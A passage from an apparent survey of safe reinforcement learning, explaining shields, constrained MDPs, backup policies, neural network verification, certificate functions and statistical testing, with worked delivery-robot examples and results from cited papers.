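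Kazemi and colleagues assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, but combining the environment with an automaton can still create dead ends, because the automaton may enter a state it cannot leave. They construct the automaton and its rewards to prevent this, and prove that a learner that maximises average reward converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments the learner did so reliably, including on problems where earlier methods failed because of such dead ends. The method can't be used for "never enter the stairwell", because a single step can permanently break that rule.

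## Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

A simple way to make a learner avoid the stairwell is to limit how often it may fall. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ d

where c_h is the cost at step h and d is a limit that the developer chooses.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The expected cost of an episode is then the probability of a fall, so a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one fall per hundred episodes. A firm that makes 1,000 deliveries a day can average ten falls a day without exceeding the limit. The learner may also use the whole allowance to make deliveries faster. If the short route is faster and ends in a fall one time in ten, the robot can take it for a tenth of its deliveries and meet the limit exactly.

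Developers often train such a policy by penalizing the learner for each fall. They raise the penalty while falls are too frequent and lower it when falls are rare, so the robot may fall many times before the penalty settles. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) point out in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that these methods also give no formal guarantee that the final policy meets the limit.

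### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed checking every action before the system carries it out. A developer computes their shield in advance, in four steps:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic and turn it into an automaton.
2. Build a cautious model of the environment. It lists everything that could follow each action, without probabilities, and can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule.
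3. Find the states from which the system can stay safe forever, even if the worst listed outcome happens every time. Start with all the states that don't break the rule. Remove any state where every action might lead outside the set, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. While the system runs, allow only actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the remaining set.

Suppose the delivery robot moves on this grid:

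| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| B | dry | wet | wet | stairwell |

Moves from dry squares always work, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. On a wet square, the robot may slide one square east whatever it tries to do.

The first round removes B3, because any action there might end in the stairwell. The second removes B2, because the robot might slide from there into B3. The other five squares stay, since the robot can go north from B1 and can remain in row A indefinitely. The shield blocks 4 of the 20 possible actions in these five squares: east from B1, and south from A2, A3 and A4.

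Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could then fill the tank. The learner's task is to save energy, but the shield's model leaves out the heater.

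### Why it works for any learner

The robot starts in a square that remained after step 3. Any allowed action keeps it within those squares whatever happens, and each of them has at least one allowed action, so the robot never has to leave them. This proof doesn't depend on the learner, so it holds even if the learner is untrained, badly trained or still changing.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the learner has picked it. Replacement also works with a policy that has already been trained. But if the shield always corrects the learner's mistakes, the learner may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

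The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If a leak makes A4 slippery but the model still lists it as dry, the robot may slide south from there into the stairwell. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, once the shield observes something the model rules out, it allows every action, because the calculation counts any run that departs from the model as safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks as little as possible. Each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The real environment may be much safer than that one. Suppose an office door opens off B2 and the robot slides on only one step in ten. If it delivers the parcel and heads north at once, it falls only if it slides twice in a row, a risk of 1%, but the shield still makes deliveries to that office impossible.

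### Shields that allow some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced a more permissive kind of shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. A probabilistic shield uses transition probabilities to calculate the lowest risk achievable after an action, and blocks the action only if that risk is above a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the robot could enter B2, where the lowest achievable risk is 1%, but not B3, where it is 10%.

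Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. A robot with a 1% chance of falling on each delivery has a 63% chance of falling at least once in 100 deliveries, even if the shield approves every step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully solve this problem.

A robot in a lift that stops at the first or second floor with equal probability illustrates their argument. On each floor the robot can take a safe route or one that always ends in a fall, and the firm accepts a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the bad route on only one floor is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both always falls. In any one run, the shield sees only one floor. If it allows the bad route on the first floor, it must block it on the second, which interferes with an acceptable policy that takes the bad route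 only on the second. If it blocks the bad route on the first floor, it interferes with an acceptable policy that takes the bad route only on the first. So no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore study compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the floor it didn't visit. It never interferes with an acceptable policy but can let the total risk exceed the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as unsafely as possible there. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions that a classical shield would.

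A third kind of shield is built from recorded choices. The program adds one choice at a time to those it allows, and keeps it only if the worst policy the shield would then permit is still within the limit. In the lift example, it would allow the bad route on whichever floor came first in the records. The program can safely add choices between episodes but not during one, because adding them during an episode would allow the bad route on whichever floor the robot had reached. This method stays within the limit and permits more than the pessimistic shield, but it may need very many recorded choices.

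### Learning the probabilities during training

Probabilistic shields need transition probabilities, which a developer rarely has. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume only that the developer knows which next states are possible. While the learner trains, their program counts outcomes and estimates a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the worst values in those ranges. The shield allows an action if the system could then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

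A strict shield can stop the learner from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner take a random action on 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it. At A4 in the grid, this would give the robot a 1.25% chance of entering the stairwell on each step, so the method doesn't fully protect the system during training. Their default ranges also have no statistical guarantee. Ranges with a guarantee need more data and were sometimes still too wide to be useful.

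The method was tested on five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. In one, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one. Without a shield, the final policy earned 9.57 on average and was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it earned 5.12 and was never unsafe. In another environment, the learner collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The adaptive shield cut unsafe episodes from 99.2% to 3.9%, but the reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the reward was 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. Much of the lost reward therefore came from having to estimate those probabilities.

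The shield must also look far enough ahead. When it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer on the two 100-step roads, it let the learner take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were again unsafe.

### Backup policies for continuous control

A drone's position, speed and tilt vary continuously, so a program can only list its states as points on a grid. Yun and colleagues used a grid of 4.9 million points to map the safe states of a simple vehicle with three state variables. With ten variables, a grid of the same resolution would need about 10²² points.

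A system can block unsafe actions by using a backup policy, which returns it to a small base set of states. The developer first proves that a simple controller can keep the system inside this set forever, for example by making it hover near one spot. Before each action, a program simulates taking the action and then following the backup policy. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in the base set, the system may take the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy, which the previous check showed to work from the current state.

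For example, a robot that moves towards a staircase at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If it makes one decision per second, it travels another 2 metres before it can decide to brake, so it may keep its speed for another second only if it is more than 4 metres from the stairs.

A poor backup policy makes this check too restrictive, because the system must stay where that policy can rescue it. Yun and colleagues therefore train the backup policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching the base set quickly and safely. They then train a second policy for the task. At each step, their method adjusts its action to the nearest one that keeps a rescue possible, using conditions based on control barrier functions.

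They tested this on a simulated quadrotor drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres while staying under a ceiling of 3 metres. Each method had 10,000 test episodes:

| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning with a price on violations | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
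| Ordinary learning with a heavy penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |

When the safety layer was removed after training, no episode was safe, because the task policy had learned to rely on the layer to correct its mistakes. Adding the layer only after training also kept every episode safe, but it made tracking 41–45% worse. Training the task policy took about 13 hours on one graphics processor, and each decision took under a millisecond. The proof holds only if the drone's response to its controls is known exactly and involves no randomness.

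Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) remove that requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Their method uses the system's movements to learn a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome together with its own uncertainty. For each step of a rescue, the method uses this model to predict a region that should contain the system. The learner may act only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside the base set.

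Each check permits a small chance of error, and these chances add up. With a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step, the proved probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 90%. Across ten simulated tasks, the proved probabilities ranged from 90% to 99%. Goodall and Belardinelli observed some violations early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were accurate, but none at the end. The proof assumes that those estimates are accurate and that the developer already has a backup policy and a base set.

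The most complex task was controlling a hopping robot with 11 state variables. Its base set was so small that the shield overrode the learner at every step. Under the shield's control, the robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so.

### Faulty sensors and states with no safe action

A shield relies entirely on sensor readings. If the robot is at A2 but its sensors place it at A1, the shield will let it go south onto the wet floor. A more cautious shield could allow only actions that are safe from every square where the robot might be, but it would block more actions. Goodall and Belardinelli's method allows for random measurement errors of a known typical size. This covers slightly inaccurate position readings, but not errors such as classifying a wet floor as dry from a camera image. Yun and colleagues leave safety rules that depend on perception to future work.

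The guarantees also assume that the system starts in a safe state. If somebody bumps the robot into B3, no action is certain to keep it off the stairs, so a classical shield has no action it can allow. Brorholt and colleagues' shield then allows the least dangerous actions, which limits the harm but does not guarantee safety. In their aircraft-avoidance environment, the shield had to do this most of the time, and 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

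### Whether safety must be separate from learning

In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) argue that full safety guarantees must come from a paradigm "separate from probabilistic inductive learning", because rare catastrophes leave too few examples for a statistical method to measure the risk. They propose a care robot in which a physics-based controller handles movement, a classical planner handles tasks, and learning adjusts both. Sifakis (2026) supports a similar division in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. Safety-critical systems need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which Sifakis says AI components alone cannot currently guarantee.

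Alshiekh and colleagues' shield fits this view, because people supply both the rule and the model. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that the separation need not be complete. Their backup policy is learned and has no proven properties, but the program checks every rescue by simulation, so a bad backup policy lowers reward without compromising safety. Yun and colleagues agree that some knowledge must come from outside, because guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

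Goodall and Belardinelli's method also learns the dynamics, so its guarantee is much weaker. In most tasks, the tolerated failure probability was one in 100,000 per step. At one decision per second, that allows a failure probability of up to 3.6% per hour, millions of times Sifakis's figure.

Physics-based models have a similar weakness, because they depend on measurements such as how well wheels grip a wet floor. Kungurtsev and colleagues' care robot must learn about a gyroscopic effect while operating. A separate safety controller also needs to know where the people and obstacles are. Sifakis credits machine learning with making such perception possible, so a controller that uses it can still fail when a neural network overlooks a pedestrian.

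## Proving that a trained policy is safe

Before a system runs, a developer can try to prove that its trained policy will not choose an unsafe action for any input in a stated region. A shield, by contrast, checks each action while the system runs.

The simplest proofs concern a single decision. The developer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the network's output, such as "with an obstacle straight ahead, never choose 'forward', even if each distance reading is wrong by up to 5 cm". A program called a neural network verifier then searches for a proof or for an input that breaks the condition. It may run out of time and return neither.

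### Bounding a network's output

Suppose a tiny network sets the delivery robot's speed from x, its distance to the stairs in metres. It has two neurons, and each outputs zero whenever its sum is negative:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 2), speed = h₁ − h₂

The robot stands still within 1 metre of the stairs, its speed increases with distance between 1 and 2 metres, and it moves at 1 metre per second beyond that. Nobody could see this from the formula for a network with thousands of neurons, so a verifier has to work it out from bounds. Suppose we want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 metres per second for any distance x from 0 to 4 metres.

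Interval bounds are the quickest method. Over this range h₁ lies between 0 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the speed is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single distance produces both.

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Here h₁ is never above the line 0.75x, which joins its values at the two ends of the range, and h₂ is never below 0.75(x − 2). Subtracting one from the other gives

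speed ≤ 0.75x − 0.75(x − 2) = 1.5

The x cancels out, so the bound has halved, but it is still above 1.2. The lower line for h₂ can have any slope from 0 to 1, and 0.75 gives the best result here. Modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

The last step is to split the region at x = 2. Below 2 metres, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so the speed is at most 1. Above 2 metres, both neurons are active and the speed is (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1. This completes the proof. Interval bounds would also have worked, but the upper half alone would have had to be split into ten pieces of 20 cm each.

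Splitting the input ranges takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 combinations to check, and a camera supplies thousands of pixels as inputs. For larger networks, verifiers often split the problem by whether a particular neuron is active instead.

### Why exact answers are expensive

If we know which neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns of activity. Marzari and colleagues cite a proof that verifying a network is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast solutions to a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

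This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − c) outputs 0 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 1 if all are false. If a network has one such neuron for each condition of the puzzle and adds up their outputs, the sum is zero only if every condition holds. (A few more neurons can penalise inputs between 0 and 1.) If zero counts as the unsafe output, finding an unsafe input means solving the puzzle.

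Every unsafe 0-or-1 input to this network is a solution to the puzzle, so counting the unsafe inputs counts the solutions. Problems at least as hard as this kind of counting are called #P-hard. They are probably harder than deciding whether a puzzle has a solution, since one solution proves that it can be solved but doesn't show how many others there are.

These are statements about the worst case, and trained networks are often easier. Developers also have good reasons to want the whole unsafe region instead of one bad input, because it shows them where to collect more training data or add a shield. Marzari and colleagues compare four ways to find it on VCAS, a task in which a network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft:

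| Method | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, was about 20,000 times faster than exact enumeration. It is useful for finding where a policy fails, but it can't show that a policy is safe, because it missed nearly a tenth of the unsafe region and an aircraft could be in the part it missed.

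### How large a network can be

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting and has won every year since 2021 (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, *Clip-and-Verify*). *Clip-and-Verify* also describes a way to discard parts of the region early. The next competition was due to present its results in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

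In 2025, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The heavy penalty makes sense because a verifier is a complicated program, and a bug could make it certify a dangerous network.

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to what the tools can do. The questions about that network concerned small changes to given photographs, sometimes to a single pixel. Networks for control tasks were much smaller. Those for aircraft collision avoidance had about 13,000 parameters and five inputs.

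Camera images are also difficult because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a vehicle 10 metres ahead. One set of problems therefore adds a second network, which takes the distance to the vehicle and four numbers describing the surroundings and generates a road image. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network with five inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but these may not include the images a real camera would take in fog.

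### Following a whole run

To rule out accidents that build up over many steps, a verifier needs a model of how the environment responds. The direct approach is to chain together one copy of the network for each step, but this greatly increases the size of the problem (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*).

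Reachability analysis starts with the set of all possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, every run from the initial set is safe for the steps computed.

The sets have to be simple shapes, such as boxes, so they usually include states that the system can't reach. Each step starts from the previous oversized set and adds more of these states. Suppose the robot starts within 1 metre of a corridor's centre line, and at each step its policy moves it halfway to the line. Interval arithmetic treats the position, between −1 and 1, and the movement, between −0.5 and 0.5, as independent, so it puts the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the interval extends 58 metres to either side of the line, although the robot is within a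 millimetre of it. Linear bounds would be exact here, but curved dynamics leave some error at each step whatever shape is used.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems of this kind. The controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. In one problem, a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables had to reach a given height and stay within 6 cm of it, over a run of 50 control steps. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting region one hundredth as wide in six dimensions.

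Verification also found real failures in a version of VCAS that follows an aircraft for ten steps. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending. When the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved the two slowest descents safe and found violations for the two fastest. With the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent was safe.

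No tool could determine whether the policy was safe on a spacecraft docking problem with just four state variables. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with distance. Frequent decisions also make verification harder. For a pole balanced on a cart, with 500 decisions in ten seconds, CORA succeeded only when the starting region was shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or under 3% of its volume.

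Training a policy on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it easier to verify. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds on an ordinary navigation controller but only 2.3 seconds on one trained this way.

### Replacing a long run with one step

Reachable sets normally give a guarantee for a fixed number of steps, but a certificate function can cover runs of any length. It assigns a number to every state, and if the numbers satisfy certain conditions over a single step, the whole run has the desired property.

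A Lyapunov function proves that a system reaches its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system gets there. Engineers often compare it to energy that drains away. For example, if a robot's Lyapunov function starts at 12 and falls by at least 0.5 per step until the robot reaches its charger, the robot arrives within 24 steps.

A barrier function proves that a system stays safe. It is at or below some threshold in every starting state, above the threshold in every unsafe state, and never crosses the threshold in one step. Suppose the robot approaches the stairs at speed v, is d metres away, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2, so a suitable function is

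B = v²/2 − d

with a threshold of zero. Full braking keeps B constant, because the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the robot covers ground. If the trained policy always brakes before B can rise above zero, the robot never goes over the edge. The verifier has to check only one step from each state where B is at most zero, although the conclusion covers runs of any length.

Mandal and colleagues combine the two ideas in a reach-while-avoid certificate, which is a function of the system's state. With thresholds of 1 and 2, for example, the function must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 2 in every unsafe one. From any state where it is at most 1, it must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal. Its value therefore starts at 1 or below and keeps falling until the goal is reached, so the system cannot enter an unsafe state on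 the way.

If nobody can find a certificate, the policy may still be safe. The search may have missed a valid certificate, or the proof may require a more complicated function than the one the developer tried.

### A 0.1% limit on failure

These conditions are too strict for a robot that sometimes slips, because one unlucky step can raise any useful function. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions on the average instead. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. It yields three kinds of certificate, all of them functions that are never negative:

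| Certificate | Further conditions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking supermartingale | Falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the goal | The system reaches the goal with probability 1 |
| Stochastic barrier function | At most 1 at the start, at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, never rises on average | The system stays safe with probability at least p |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale | As for the stochastic barrier, but falls on average by a fixed amount until the goal | The system reaches the goal safely with probability at least p |

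For p = 0.999, the function must be at least 1,000 in every unsafe state. To see why this limits the chance of failure to 0.1%, stop the run as soon as the function reaches 1,000. Its average began at 1 or less and never rises, so at any later time it is still at most 1. Let q be the probability that the run has stopped by then. Stopped runs contribute at least 1,000q to the average and the other runs can't contribute less than zero, so

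1,000q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 0.001

This bound holds for every length of run, so it also limits the chance that the system ever fails. In the same way, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't borrow has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever holding £1,000.

Suppose the robot is on a slippery corridor, five squares from the stairs and five from its charger. Each step takes it one square towards the charger with probability 0.8 and one square towards the stairs with probability 0.2. The run ends when it gets to either. If d is its distance from the stairs, let

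V = 4^(5−d)

V is 1 at the start and 1,024 at the stairs. A step towards the stairs multiplies V by 4 and a step away divides it by 4, so the average value of V after one step is 0.2 × 4V + 0.8 × V/4 = V. The chance of a fall is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. The exact chance is 1 in 1,025, so the bound is nearly exact here.

The proof fails if a wall replaces the charger. A robot beside the wall that tries to move further from the drop stays where it is, so the average of V after the step rises to 0.2 × 4V + 0.8V = 1.6V. The conclusion would also be false, because a robot that wanders the corridor forever will eventually have enough bad luck to fall.

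The 0.1% applies to each run, so the risk still adds up over many deliveries.

### Learning a certificate from its mistakes

Finding such a function by hand is difficult for all but simple systems. Older automatic methods mostly require the system and the certificate to be polynomials. Chatterjee and colleagues use one neural network for the policy and another for the certificate, and train them in a loop with a verifier:

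1. Train a first policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train both networks on a grid of states. The loss is positive wherever the certificate is too high in a starting state, too low in an unsafe state, or does not fall enough on average after a step.
3. Divide the whole state space into cells and check the conditions. Interval bounds on the certificate settle the starting and unsafe cells.
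4. If some cells fail, add their centres to the training data and return to step 2. If a failure seems to come only from loose bounds, divide the cell more finely.
5. If every cell passes, output the policy with its certificate. If time runs out, output nothing.

The hardest condition to check is that the certificate falls on average, because there is usually no formula for the expected value of a neural network. The verifier also divides the random disturbances into cells, bounds the certificate in each, and adds up the results. It does this only at the centre of each state cell, but requires a larger fall there than the one in the definition. If the average fall varies by at most 5 per unit of distance between states, and every point in a cell is within 0.01 of the centre, an extra fall of 0.05 at the centre ensures that the condition holds throughout the cell.

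Poor learning can make the loop take longer or end with no answer but, as with the learned backup policy in the section on shields, it can't make the result unsound.

The main limitation is again the grid, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025) lists scale as an open challenge and describes one remedy, dividing a long task into short ones with a certificate for each. In a nine-room example, the system has to cross several rooms without hitting a wall, and a policy for the whole journey was hard to verify.

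For systems without randomness, Mandal and colleagues avoid the grid by using standard network verifiers to check the conditions. They also make the certificate easier to learn by fixing its value in advance in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network only has to learn values for the remaining states. They combined this with a chain of certificates for successive regions to verify a spacecraft controller against several requirements, including a nonlinear speed limit like the one on which the reachability tools failed.

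### What researchers have certified

Certified systems are still small. VNN-COMP 2025 included certificate networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, for systems with two to six inputs. Another set of problems, on the stability of a simplified drone moving in a vertical plane, used networks with 275 parameters and six inputs. Much recent work aims to make certificates easier to find or less dependent on an exact model.

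The rule that a Lyapunov function must fall at every step can make a policy hard to certify. For example, a robot that drives around a wall may first have to move away from its goal. Long, Cortes and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require a fall only on average over several steps. Values of 10, 11 and 8 would break the usual rule but satisfy theirs, because the average of 11 and 8 is 9.5, which is below 10. They train a network to add a correction to the value function that reinforcement learning already produces. This certified the stability of policies on standard simulated control tasks from Gymnasium and DeepMind Control. When they trained the policy and certificate together, they could certify a larger region of starting states than with the usual rule.

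A certificate proved for one model may fail if the real system differs slightly. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) train certificates that allow for such differences. Suppose a certificate's value falls by at least 0.2 per step and changes by at most 4 per metre. If the robot lands up to 4 cm from where the model predicts, the value can be at most 0.16 higher than expected, so it still falls. On an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task, this training increased the size of the disturbance they could certify by a factor of up to 4.6, and success rates under strong disturbances were up to 2.4 times higher. The developer still has to know how large the disturbances can be.

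Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with the right reward, ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a certificate directly. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step at its charger and nothing elsewhere, stays at the charger once it arrives, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The value at the charger is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Ten steps away the value is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, about 3.49, and nine steps away it is about 3.87. Subtracting these values from 10 gives 6.51 and 6.13. The resulting function is never negative and falls as the robot approaches the charger.

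Their theorems extend this to every rule in linear temporal logic, including "keep returning", and to continuous states. One version of the reward requires knowing which regions the policy never leaves, while the other requires only the rule. In both cases the policy must already satisfy the rule with probability 1, so the method can't certify a policy that is safe 99.9% of the time.

Their experiments used small grid worlds, where they could compute values exactly. Estimated values may be harder to use. In the first version, the guaranteed fall is (1 − γ)γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount factor and the robot needs up to H steps on average to reach a reward. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this is about 0.0000004 on a scale that goes up to 100, so a small error in a neural network's estimate could make the check fail.

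### Checking a blood bank's ordering policy

When a system has few enough states, a developer can skip certificates and calculate the exact probability of failure. Gross (2026) did this in *COOL-MC* for a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, while ordering too few endangers patients. The policy is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and its inputs are the day of the week, the pending order and the stock of platelets of each age.

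The program starts from the initial state, looks up what the policy would order, and adds every state that could follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state. The full problem has 1,684,220 states, but the trained policy could reach only 5,209 of those relevant to running out of stock. A model checker, which computes the probabilities of events in such a system, then calculated a 2.9% chance of running out at least once in 200 steps (about 100 days). The chance of filling the store completely was 1.1%.

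Roughly half of the stockouts came without warning, when a day of high demand used up a stock of at least five units. An average reward would not have shown this.

For comparison with the trained policy, model checking of the full problem found the best possible policy, which had a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion. The blood bank could use that policy for a problem of this size, but larger versions soon become too big to solve in full. Checking one trained policy remains feasible at larger sizes than solving the full problem does.

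The 2.9% is exact for the model, which uses demand data from one region of the Netherlands. The model groups platelets into units of four and cuts off demand above 20 units a day. A hospital with different demand would have to repeat the work.

### What remains out of reach

Every proof in this section that covers a whole run needs a model of the system. Zikelic states that formal verification isn't possible when the dynamics are a black box. A developer can still train a certificate from data, monitor its conditions during operation, and retrain when one fails. A violation gives some warning before an accident, but the absence of violations doesn't prove that the policy is safe. Marzari and colleagues add that when the environment is uncertain, it isn't even clear whether a guarantee should cover the policy alone, the policy with one model, or the policy with a set of models.

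Policies with memory are harder to verify because their next action depends on an internal state as well as the current observation. The verifier has to compute which internal states a real history could produce. Nobody has an efficient way to do this, so existing methods include internal states that can never occur. They may report a failure that could never happen, or bounds too loose to prove the policy safe.

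Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have both this problem and a more basic one. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the network stays nonlinear even when the verifier has fixed which neurons are active, and the bounds are looser as a result. The vision transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 used two networks with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classified about 60% of images correctly. For each image, verifiers had 100 seconds to determine whether changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range could change the label.

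The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. One delivery robot has 81 states, and ten have about 10¹⁹ joint states. Checking each robot separately takes much less computation, but Marzari and colleagues consider when separate checks are enough to be an open question. Two robots may each be safe in an empty corridor and still collide in a doorway, because each policy was proved safe with the other robot's position held fixed.

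## Guarantees from test runs and calibration data

A developer who has no model of the system can still run the policy many times and count the failures. Suppose the delivery robot completes n test runs without a fall. If its true chance of falling were p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This is below 5% once pn reaches 3, so n clean runs show with 95% confidence that

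failure rate < 3/n

The 95% means that a robot with a failure rate of 3/n or more passes the test less than one time in 20. As with the plan checker, it is not the probability that a robot which passed has a failure rate below 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or more than eight years for a firm that makes 1,000 deliveries a day. Showing Sifakis's figure of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for a single machine. If the number of runs, n, is fixed in advance, the test still gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate when some runs fail. The limit rises from about 3/n with no failures to 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

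The runs must be independent, so no shared circumstance may affect many of them. The firm learns almost nothing about wet floors from a thousand runs on one dry day. The test conditions must also match later use, with the same mix of buildings, floors and loads, and nobody may change the policy after the test. Somebody must also notice every failure.

### Testing many policies

The 3/n rule also assumes that the developer tests only one policy. If a developer tests 20 bad policies, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

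Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, automate this kind of search. Their program trains a neural network on a small set of simulated scenarios, tests it on random new ones, and adds any scenarios where it fails to the training set. The program repeats this until a test produces no failures. It then certifies with 99% confidence that, under the final policy, at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a reward below a stated minimum.

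For a single policy, 459 runs without a failure would be enough for this certificate, but Curcio and colleagues' policies had to pass well over 1,000. A policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios has less than a one-in-20,000 chance of passing 1,000 runs without a failure, so even after a search through 200 such policies, the risk of certifying one of them would be below 1%.

The hardest task was to make a simulated humanoid run without falling. It took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while standard methods need 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. The certificate supports only the claim that the humanoid falls in at most 1% of scenarios, though Curcio and colleagues write that it never falls. They also ran the safety part of the test on 25 policies from a public library, and 19 failed.

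### Using the same data for training and testing

The 3/n rule requires test runs that were not used in training. Two other kinds of bound let a developer use the same data to train the system and to compute the bound.

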